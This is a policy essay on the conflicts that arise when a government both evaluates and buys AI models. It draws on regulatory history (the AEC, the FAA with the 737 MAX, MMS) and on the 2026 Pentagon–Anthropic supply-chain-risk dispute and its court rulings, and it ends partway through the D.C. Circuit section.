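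Vague preferences can also make firms give up. If displeasing the authority would cost $55 million, a developer that knew the required level was 50% would spend $50 million to meet it. A developer that had to guess would need to spend $60 million to be sure of meeting it, so it would do better to accept the displeasure or abandon the product. The political scientists Montagnes and Wolton found a similar problem in a formal model of investment, in which uncertainty about future requirements can deter firms from investing. In their model, a fixed rule is sometimes better than leaving decisions to an official, even an unbiased one. But fixed rules do not adapt when circumstances change.

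### Wu's defence of agency threats

Tim Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) defends the use of informal threats by regulators. These are warning letters, official speeches and private meetings in which an agency indicates that it may act against some kind of behaviour. Most legal scholars regarded such threats as a way for agencies to avoid proper procedure. Wu, a law professor at Columbia, thought they could be the best choice when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, because a formal rule might lock a mistake into law for years, while doing nothing would leave the public without oversight at a critical time. He found threats much harder to justify in settled industries.

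One of his examples was a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including their customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) describes what followed. The FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company settled and made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The law professor Lawrence Lessig later told a Senate committee that the case had sent other network providers a clear message. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the FCC had no authority to enforce a similar policy against Comcast, a much larger company.

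Brito objected that Wu had presented a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start writing a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary. The law also allows emergency rules. But threats give officials power without predictable procedures to restrain it. In January 2010, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned 78 retailers that it might act if they sold rayon clothes labelled as bamboo. Brito found nothing in the letter to show that the agency had evidence against the retailers who received it. Wu had seen an advantage in private threats because they can stop an activity before the agency knows the facts, but they can also stop a retailer from selling clothes whose labels are accurate.

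Brito is right that agencies have more options than Wu allowed, but those options can be slow. The FCC did not adopt formal rules based on Powell's principles until 2010, six years after his speech. ChatGPT did not exist six years before December 2026. An AI agency that waited for a finished rule would probably be regulating models that were no longer in use.

However, Wu's defence does not easily extend to a government that also buys the product. In asking when agencies should use threats, he assumed that they could not enforce them. In the bamboo case, a retailer that disagreed with the FTC could keep selling and wait to see whether the agency had a case. An AI developer that ignores a hint from its largest customer may lose the contract without any legal proceedings.

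Wu's argument also depends on who is making the threats, so someone who trusted Powell with informal threats in 2004 also has to consider who might be using them 20 years later. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026) criticises the Trump administration for using informal pressure at the same two agencies. The FTC sent warning letters to Apple and the major credit-card networks, and the FCC threatened holders of broadcasting licences. The think tank argued that the administration had shifted coercion over speech from social media platforms to the companies that finance, rate and carry speech.

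### What alternating bank examiners reveal

Firms often have some choice of regulator, which makes it hard to measure how a regulator affects them. American banks can change regulators by changing their charters, so a bank with a lenient supervisor may have sought one out. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using data from 1996 to 2010 on state-chartered banks where federal and state examiners alternate. They switch every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks, whatever the bank's financial condition.

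Federal and state examiners apply the same rules and grade banks from 1, the best, to 5. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the management grade, where examiners have the most discretion. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the states' leniency largely to concern about the local economy, and partly to a shortage of money and skilled staff. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

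Federal supervision also led banks to report more capital, more bad loans and lower profits. The effects were small, between 3% and 5% of a standard deviation for each extra quarter of federal supervision. Most of this is probably ordinary compliance, because federal examiners had visited the banks and told them what to correct.

However, some of the changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, when banks' expenses, profits and reported bad loans started to adjust. The banks knew that the examiners were coming and that a worse grade could raise the cost of deposit insurance. This is one of the few direct measurements of what firms do in anticipation of a stricter regulator.

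The early changes may have made the banks' accounts more accurate, because the banks admitted to more bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues called these changes window-dressing, but admitting to more bad loans hardly makes a bank look better. The stricter examiners may also have had good reason to be strict. The gap between federal and state grades was larger in states where more banks failed, and a larger gap at an individual bank predicted that it would later become a "problem bank". However, that label means a grade of 4 or 5 from the examiners themselves.

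The evidence of anticipation is still modest. The banks' capital showed little sign of it, and the 2013 version of the paper describes the early changes without giving the estimates. Anticipating the regulator was also easier for the banks than it is for an AI developer, because they knew which regulator was coming next and were familiar with the grading system. The study had no variation in how much the examiners could harm a bank outside the examination, so it cannot show how much more the banks would have done if the examiners had also been their largest customers.

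If firms prepare more carefully for a strict examiner, that examiner will find less to criticise. The true difference in strictness between the federal and state examiners is therefore probably larger than the difference in their grades. Similarly, an AI evaluator that developers fear may report better results than a lenient one because developers prepare more carefully for its tests.

### What FDA deadlines reveal

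Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and the agency has agreed to deadlines for its reviews. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn investigated whether drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline were less safe. After the FDA pointed out mistakes, Carpenter published corrected figures for approvals from 1993 to 2005, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved just before a deadline, 15% later received the FDA's most serious type of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

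The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction reduced the ratio from almost 5:1 to 3:1. The revised percentages represent only about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings can noticeably change them. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found the same association over a longer period. Decisions piled up just before the deadlines, and the researchers suggested that reviewers were rushing the final discussions about a drug's label and how to manage its risks. The association could instead arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and are more dangerous, so the researchers ran further tests that matched drugs with similar ones. These tests make that explanation less likely but don't rule it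 out. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, is a critical comment on the study. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also replied to the 2008 paper.

If the deadlines did cause the safety problems, the FDA put speed ahead of the less measurable goal of safety, as Biber's theory would predict. The agency was itself adjusting to what it expected Congress to notice.

The approval dates and later warnings in the deadline studies do not show whether drug companies anticipated how reviewers would act. A company might have submitted a weaker application because it expected reviewers to be short of time, or a stronger one in the hope of an early decision. To find out, researchers would need to compare the applications that companies prepared before and after 1992, including the ones they decided not to send.

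### Why anticipation is hard to prove

When a firm correctly anticipates what a regulator wants, there is no order or refusal to investigate and no decision for a court to review. *Ruling by bullying* describes threats of regulation as a way for a state to use its regulatory power while keeping it dormant. Firms can comply in anticipation without any threat, and the government can then truthfully say that it asked for nothing.

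Companies' accounts of government pressure are unreliable. A company that gave in to pressure would probably rather say that it acted responsibly, while one that wants less regulation has a reason to complain of pressure that didn't exist. Companies' actions may also be ambiguous, since a limited release, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, could reflect the developer's own worries, an official request or a guess about what officials would want.

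*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) uses a model of product approval to show that large firms can have an advantage even when the regulator is not captured. If large firms do better than small ones, they may have influenced the regulator or learned how to please it, but the pattern alone does not prove either. We therefore can't infer a firm's motives from the fact that it usually gets approval.

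In the effort model, prudence depends on a, the firm's own gain from safety, and anticipation depends on g, its gain from pleasing the authority. A better test is therefore to look for cases where g changes and a does not. Suppose two developers have similar models, and the government begins contract negotiations with only one of them. If that developer's matching effort rises from 20% to 50% while its rival's stays at 20%, prudence is a poor explanation, because both face the same dangers. If both developers change their effort after a major cyberattack, they may simply have learned that their models are more dangerous than they thought.

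Researchers could also look at what a company neglects. A prudent developer has reason to fix a serious fault even if officials don't test for it, but one that mainly wants to please officials will concentrate on what they can see. An independent tester could check for this with secret questions on two equally serious risks, only one of which interests the government. If the developer's model improved greatly on that risk alone, this would suggest that the developer was anticipating what the government wanted, unless that risk was much easier to fix.

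Genuine agreement is harder to rule out, because a developer's staff may come to share the government's view after months of working with its testers. The company's behaviour after the government loses its leverage is more informative. A company that agrees with a practice should continue it after the contract has ended or the officials who favoured it have left. If the company only meant to please them, it has a reason to drop the practice. But it may also keep a practice it disagrees with, because the change is expensive to reverse or because it expects the same officials to return after the next election.

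Internal documents would be the most direct evidence. A memo that weighed the cost of a safeguard against a minister's likely reaction would show what the company believed and why it acted. Courts and legislative committees can sometimes obtain such papers. But lawyers often advise staff not to put this reasoning in writing, and experienced managers may not need to discuss it.

The banking researchers could compare thousands of examinations on a fixed schedule with accounts that banks file every quarter. CAISI has agreements with only five developers. They release models at different times and have different relations with the government, and much of their safety work is secret. Even if anticipation strongly affected all five, it would be hard to separate that effect from other influences on them.

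## What happened when other agencies combined these roles

Some agencies that combined such roles have much longer records than CAISI. The US government reorganised three of them after critics argued that promoting an industry, or earning money from it, had made the agency a lax regulator. In each case the critics had some good evidence, but combined roles explain only part of what went wrong.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

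Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to private companies and left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judged that these jobs were hard to separate but incompatible within one agency. Both were historians at the agency that took over regulation when the AEC was broken up, so they might be expected to approve of the break-up, but they also report a good deal in the AEC's defence.

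The AEC devoted much of its attention to promoting nuclear power because electricity companies were hesitant. Nuclear plants cost more than coal plants, and nobody expected quick profits. The AEC offered to do research for the companies in its own laboratories, subsidise some of the companies' own research and waive certain fuel charges for seven years. Its overseers in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, still thought the AEC was moving too slowly. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology at birth.

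In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside experts had reservations about its safety, but the commissioners granted a construction permit anyway. The AEC licensed reactors in two steps, which let a company start building before it had answered every safety question. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

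The AEC's conflict of interest is easier to see in its research budget. As reactors grew larger in the 1960s, its experts began to worry that if a broken pipe drained the cooling water, the fuel would melt through the containment building. In October 1967, an AEC task force accepted that the building might not hold. The public's safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which engineers had hardly tested. The AEC was planning a reactor in Idaho to test the system, but it took money from that project and from other safety research to develop fast breeder reactors.

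In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core that was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The results did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed so much from a real reactor. But the AEC tried to keep them secret, even from the Joint Committee. At the time, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder, and electricity companies were pressing for faster licences.

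The AEC published interim safety rules in June 1971, before its task force on the problem had finished. The rules would force some plants to run at lower temperatures, so the agency did more than protect its reputation. But scientists in its own laboratories doubted that the rules were adequate, and the secrecy made critics less willing to believe the AEC when it said they were.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that different agencies should promote and regulate it. In October 1974, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which gave regulation to the NRC and development to the Energy Research and Development Administration. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025), and the development agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

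Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. That is not very surprising, because the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its rules.

Demands for reform have continued ever since, as *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) describes. In recent years critics have mainly complained that the NRC is too slow and cautious. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the commission not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 2025 called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. The NRC has a reason to be cautious, because it gets the blame if a reactor melts down but little credit for the electricity reactors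 produce, though its critics may still be wrong about how cautious it should be.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics blamed this dual mandate for weak supervision of the airline. Congress removed most of the promotional mandate later that year.

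Another combination of roles remained at the FAA. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. These employees represent the regulator but work for the company that wants the approval.

Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of a much older aircraft. Its flight-control software included MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor on the outside of the plane. Bad sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

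The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA had significantly misunderstood Boeing's MCAS software, according to Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021). The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. Its guidance was also poorly suited to new technology in existing aircraft models.

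The inspector general also criticized the delegation system. Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the employees who acted for the FAA were independent enough. Insurance Journal reported in *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) that the FAA had still not set up thorough oversight of these employees and was short of engineers.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had also investigated, and its final report in September 2020 was harsher. It concluded that the delegation system created inherent conflicts of interest. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had failed to pass on important information, and FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. Better engineers and fuller information can help an agency that misunderstands a system, but more engineers will not help much if managers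 overrule the ones who do understand it.

The committee's investigation led to a bipartisan law passed in December 2020, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021). The law requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and manufacturers to disclose critical safety information. Shepardson (2021) reported for Reuters that the FAA also accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

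The 737 MAX returned to service after 20 months on the ground. In *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, Gates (2021) quoted the inspector general's view that "much work remains". In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The fault was in production rather than design, but accident investigators again criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

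### The Minerals Management Service

In 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS). It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced safety rules on the companies' rigs.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months, the largest offshore spill in US history. Critics argued that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had been lax because it wanted companies to lease and produce more. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) called the disaster entirely preventable and criticised the agency for failing to restrain BP, which had leased the rig.

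The agency already had a terrible reputation. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with company staff, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). After the explosion, some of the agency's scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled them when their studies found environmental risks.

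Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and announced its break-up about a month after the explosion. A separate revenue office opened in October 2010. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety.

No spill on that scale has followed, but this is weak evidence that the break-up worked. MMS had one such disaster in about 28 years. If the risk was 1 in 28 each year and the break-up did not reduce it, there was still a 58% chance of no such spill in the next 15 years. Offshore spills were historically low until MMS's last year, but that is also weak evidence that it regulated well, because a regulator could look competent for decades while the risk of a rare disaster was growing.

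The separation of leasing from safety lasted less than 15 years. On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The department expects better coordination and less duplication, and says it will keep all existing safety rules (Rigzone, *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*). The offshore industry had complained that having two agencies administer the same law caused delays and inconsistencies. Democratic lawmakers thought the merger could weaken oversight and asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Revenue collection remains in a separate office (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*).

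### How agencies with several missions perform

The public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan compared a broad set of federal agencies in *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard dissertation (2012) that became a book with the same title (2017). He chose a broad set because people remember agencies that had several missions and a disaster, but seldom think about agencies that have several missions and do well, or that have one mission and fail.

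Carrigan used ratings from the White House budget office, which assessed almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Each rating included a score from 0 to 100 for how far the programme had achieved its goals. He combined the scores of 1,062 programmes into one score for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
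|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other programmes | 38 | 47.9 |

The 38 multi-purpose regulators scored 9 points below the other agencies on average. If the two groups performed equally well, a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about the same after Carrigan allowed for the agencies' funding and parent departments. A Cato Institute review of the book put multi-purpose regulators 32% below other regulators and 17% below agencies that do not regulate. These figures seem to reverse the comparison. In the table, the other groups score 32% and 17% higher than multi-purpose regulators, which puts multi-purpose regulators 24% and 15% lower.

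These agencies' regulatory programmes scored about the same as their other programmes, averaging 49.0 against 48.2. If the agencies had neglected regulation for the sake of their other work, the regulatory programmes should have scored lower. This fits poorly with the usual account of the AEC and MMS, in which safety loses out to promotion. The averages could combine some agencies that neglect regulation with others that neglect everything else, but overall, multi-purpose regulators seem to do both jobs somewhat badly.

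Confusion about goals explains part of the gap. In government surveys, 29% of staff at multi-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. But the multi-purpose regulators still scored significantly worse after Carrigan allowed for this difference.

Carrigan also looked at agencies that ran programmes for buying equipment and services alongside any other kind of programme. They scored about 5 points higher than the rest, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The result therefore gives no sign that purchasing generally harms an agency's other work. However, the comparison does not separate out agencies that buy from the companies they regulate, which is the relevant group for AI.

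The data have other weaknesses. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so a few unusual ones could shift that average. The ratings came from George W. Bush's White House, and agencies with a more conservative reputation received noticeably higher scores, although Carrigan allowed for this in some of his tests. Congress may also give several missions to agencies whose work is unusually difficult. Comparing different agencies also cannot show what would happen if Congress split one of them.

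### Whether combined missions caused the offshore failure

Carrigan also studied MMS in detail and doubted that collecting revenue had made it lax about safety. The revenue staff worked mostly in Colorado and the offshore staff mostly around the Gulf of Mexico. The two groups had different skills and shared few computer systems, so rig inspectors had little to do with the people who collected royalties.

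The worst misconduct was in a revenue programme that accepted oil from companies instead of money and then sold it. Congress held critical hearings about revenue collection for years, while the offshore group won awards and attracted little criticism. If MMS had been sacrificing safety to collect revenue well, one would expect more criticism of the offshore group than of revenue collection. This evidence is indirect, though, because Congress may not have noticed weak safety work until people died.

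Some critics thought the fees MMS kept for its own budget made it dependent on the oil companies. Carrigan and Poole (2015) pointed out in *Structuring Regulators* that these fees came from leases that were not yet producing oil. MMS would therefore have kept more money by refusing companies permission to produce. The royalties that went to the Treasury did depend on production, but they did not pay for the agency's staff.

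The argument is weaker for leasing and safety, because the staff who did them worked closely together in the same offshore group. Carrigan accepted that the goals of the two jobs could conflict, but he attributed the agency's emphasis on drilling mainly to presidents, Congress and public opinion, which increasingly favoured more domestic oil from the mid-1990s. In 1995, for example, Congress passed a law that reduced royalties on deep-water oil. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same presidents and much the same public opinion.

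Carrigan did not claim that MMS had regulated well, and its structure still deserves some of the blame alongside political pressure. A president who wants more drilling can tell the head of a combined agency to speed up leasing, and that person also decides how many inspectors to hire. If the safety bureau has its own director, the president has to pressure that director too, and someone may notice. The 2026 merger reunited leasing and safety, the two missions most likely to conflict, and left out the revenue work, which Carrigan thought had done little harm to safety.

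### What separation costs

Watt created MMS because divided responsibility had failed. Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management handled offshore leasing and the US Geological Survey supervised the drilling. They duplicated some tasks and overlooked others. The Geological Survey also collected royalties, but the scientists who ran it paid little attention to this and did it badly. Watt combined the offshore jobs so that the staff would coordinate, and put royalty collection in its own group so that nobody would neglect it.

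Separating the two groups inside the agency protected each from the other's goals, but the royalty collectors had trouble getting the production data they needed as a result. In December 2007, a little over two years before the explosion, a government panel recommended joint teams and compatible computer systems. Carrigan and Poole found the same trade-off in the wider research on regulators. Separate offices, different professions and incompatible computers reduce confusion about goals, but they also remove much of the benefit of having one agency.

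Congress faced a similar choice after the 2008 financial crisis. Some members wanted to stop the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from supervising banks, because it might protect struggling banks to hide its mistakes in monetary policy. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, replied that close contact with banks gave it the expertise and data it needed. Congress let the Federal Reserve keep supervising banks but created a vice chairman responsible for supervision. It moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which had its own head but was formally still part of the Federal Reserve.

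Where few people understand the technology, the larger drawback of separating these roles may be that it divides the experts. Suppose CAISI and the NSA together have 12 specialists who can test whether a model is able to break into a well-defended network, and a thorough test takes eight of them. One shared team could test a model properly. If a law put six in each agency and forbade them to work together, neither agency could, and both would depend more on what the developer told them. Similarly, the FAA had already lost most of its promotional mandate but still depended on Boeing's engineers to tell it what MCAS did.

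A new agency also takes time to become effective, and it may remain open to political pressure. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the laws against discrimination at work and has no industry to promote. Carrigan and Poole note that it brought fewer lawsuits almost immediately after President Reagan appointed a general counsel sympathetic to business in 1981. The number rose again just as abruptly when the general counsel left.

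The evidence therefore gives only modest support for splitting agencies. Multi-purpose regulators perform worse on average, but nobody has good before-and-after measurements from a large number of splits. Governments usually split an agency straight after a disaster, when they also hire more inspectors and write new rules, and when companies are unusually careful. Any improvement could come from those changes rather than from the split.

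### How far the cases apply to AI

Of the three, the AEC most resembles a government that tests AI models and also wants to use them. It made nuclear weapons and wanted fast breeders to succeed, and it withheld worrying test results from the committee that oversaw it. An agency that tests AI models in secret could do the same. But the AEC wanted a whole industry to grow, while a government that buys AI models may care about only one or two suppliers and be willing to see another fail.

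The FAA's experience applies to any evaluator that depends on the developer for information, even one that doesn't want to buy or promote anything. CAISI's testers rely on developers' staff. If a developer changes its model after the test, as companies often do, the testers may understand the new version no better than the FAA understood MCAS. The comparison is limited because CAISI does not let developers' employees approve models on its behalf. The inspector general's criticisms concerned the FAA's oversight of Boeing, not the Pentagon's purchases of its aircraft.

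MMS is a poor guide to how a government agency behaves as a customer, because it received money from companies instead of paying them. The closest comparison is its oil-selling programme, where staff did business with the companies every day and where the misconduct was concentrated. Government officials who negotiate AI contracts also deal with companies commercially, which is a reason to keep them away from the testers. The misconduct at MMS is only weak evidence about how testers would behave if they had no involvement in contracts.

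None of the three agencies bought the product it regulated in the way that the Pentagon buys AI models. Closer comparisons elsewhere in the government include the Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons and the NSA's part in a flawed cryptographic standard. Both concern buying or using a technology, but in neither case does an agency decide whether the public may have it.

Critics of the AEC, the FAA and MMS all feared that the regulator would be too lenient, so reformers tried to make it stricter. Greater strictness would be the wrong remedy for an AI evaluator whose government is in a dispute with a developer and would gain from a bad result. Carrigan's scores do not help here either, because they measure how far agencies met their goals, and a regulator that approved dangerous products could receive the same score as one that blocked safe ones.

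## Sanctions by a government customer: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop its last restrictions on how the military could use its Claude models. It threatened to declare the company a risk to national security if it refused. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the threat. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted legally.

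### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

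National security agencies used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions, which existed only in the contract.

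In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and he thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. A promise to obey the law does not address the surveillance objection. For example, the law might let an agency buy location records for millions of people because nobody used to have time to read them all. An AI model could do so, and that would be a lawful use.

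Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Both sides also argued their case in public. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic missed it, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

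The Pentagon's two threats make more sense together as negotiating tactics. The Pentagon could argue that Claude was essential without the restrictions and dangerous with them, but its later legal case depended on the fear that Anthropic might sabotage its own models, and a company forced to supply a product has more reason to sabotage it than a willing one. On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

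### The announcements of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred an airline that carried soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

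Agencies with no part in the dispute began to comply with the president's post the same day. The General Services Administration suspended every Claude model on its USAi platform. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. In early March, offices of the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, removed Anthropic's products from their systems. None of these agencies cited an evaluation of the models.

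The Pentagon wrote its justification after the announcement. On Monday 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, completed a four-page memo on the risk from Anthropic, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for such assessments when they involved AI.

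Michael's two jobs created a conflict of interest. He had to judge accurately whether Anthropic was dangerous, but he was also negotiating with the company and gained if it feared his judgment. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". He may well still have believed every word of the memo, just as the mayor of Monroeville may have judged every driver fairly.

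### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth used two laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
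| Which agencies can use it | The Pentagon | Federal agencies generally |
| Court that reviewed the designation | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The Pentagon's orders gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

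Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress sends challenges under section 4713 directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

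### The California judgment

In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote the law to deal with hidden threats, such as malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government could not point to any evidence that the company had planned or attempted sabotage.

The Pentagon's explanation also changed during the case. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on its distrust of the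 company.

Lin found that Hegseth had violated procedures required by the law and the Pentagon's own regulations. He had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the government produced no evidence that anyone had considered them. His letters to Congress lacked the discussion of alternatives that the law requires, and the risk assessment came from the wrong official. She also held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let the company reply before acting, since Anthropic could easily have corrected the government's mistake about the company's access to installed models.

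The First Amendment protects companies from government retaliation for what they say. A company has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin thought the government's own words made its motive plain. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. But they also said they feared secret changes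 to the model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, Anthropic's signature on 27 February would not have removed the danger, yet Hegseth had been willing to accept it.

Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Henderson's dissent

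In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The main question was whether a developer "manipulates" its own product by training it to refuse certain tasks.

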